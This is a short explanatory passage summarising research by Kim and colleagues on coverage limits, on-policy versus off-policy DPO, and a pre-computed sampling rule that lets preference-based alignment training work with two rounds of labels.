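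Poor coverage can slow the start of training even when the learner collects new labels. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, in the worst case, an online learner needs roughly as many samples as the target's coverage coefficient before it makes progress. If the starting model gives a good response once in a million times, the first batches will probably not include one.

Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO on practical alignment tasks and improved steadily from round to round. They report similar results for their new methods, which learn from reward differences instead of preference labels, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds. They also warn that training repeatedly on the same AI annotator's judgements can cause overfitting.

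Much of the benefit may come from choosing informative responses rather than from updating many times. Kim and colleagues design a sampling rule, computable before training starts, that spreads comparisons across the feature directions that matter. With this rule, their method needs only two rounds of data, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target.
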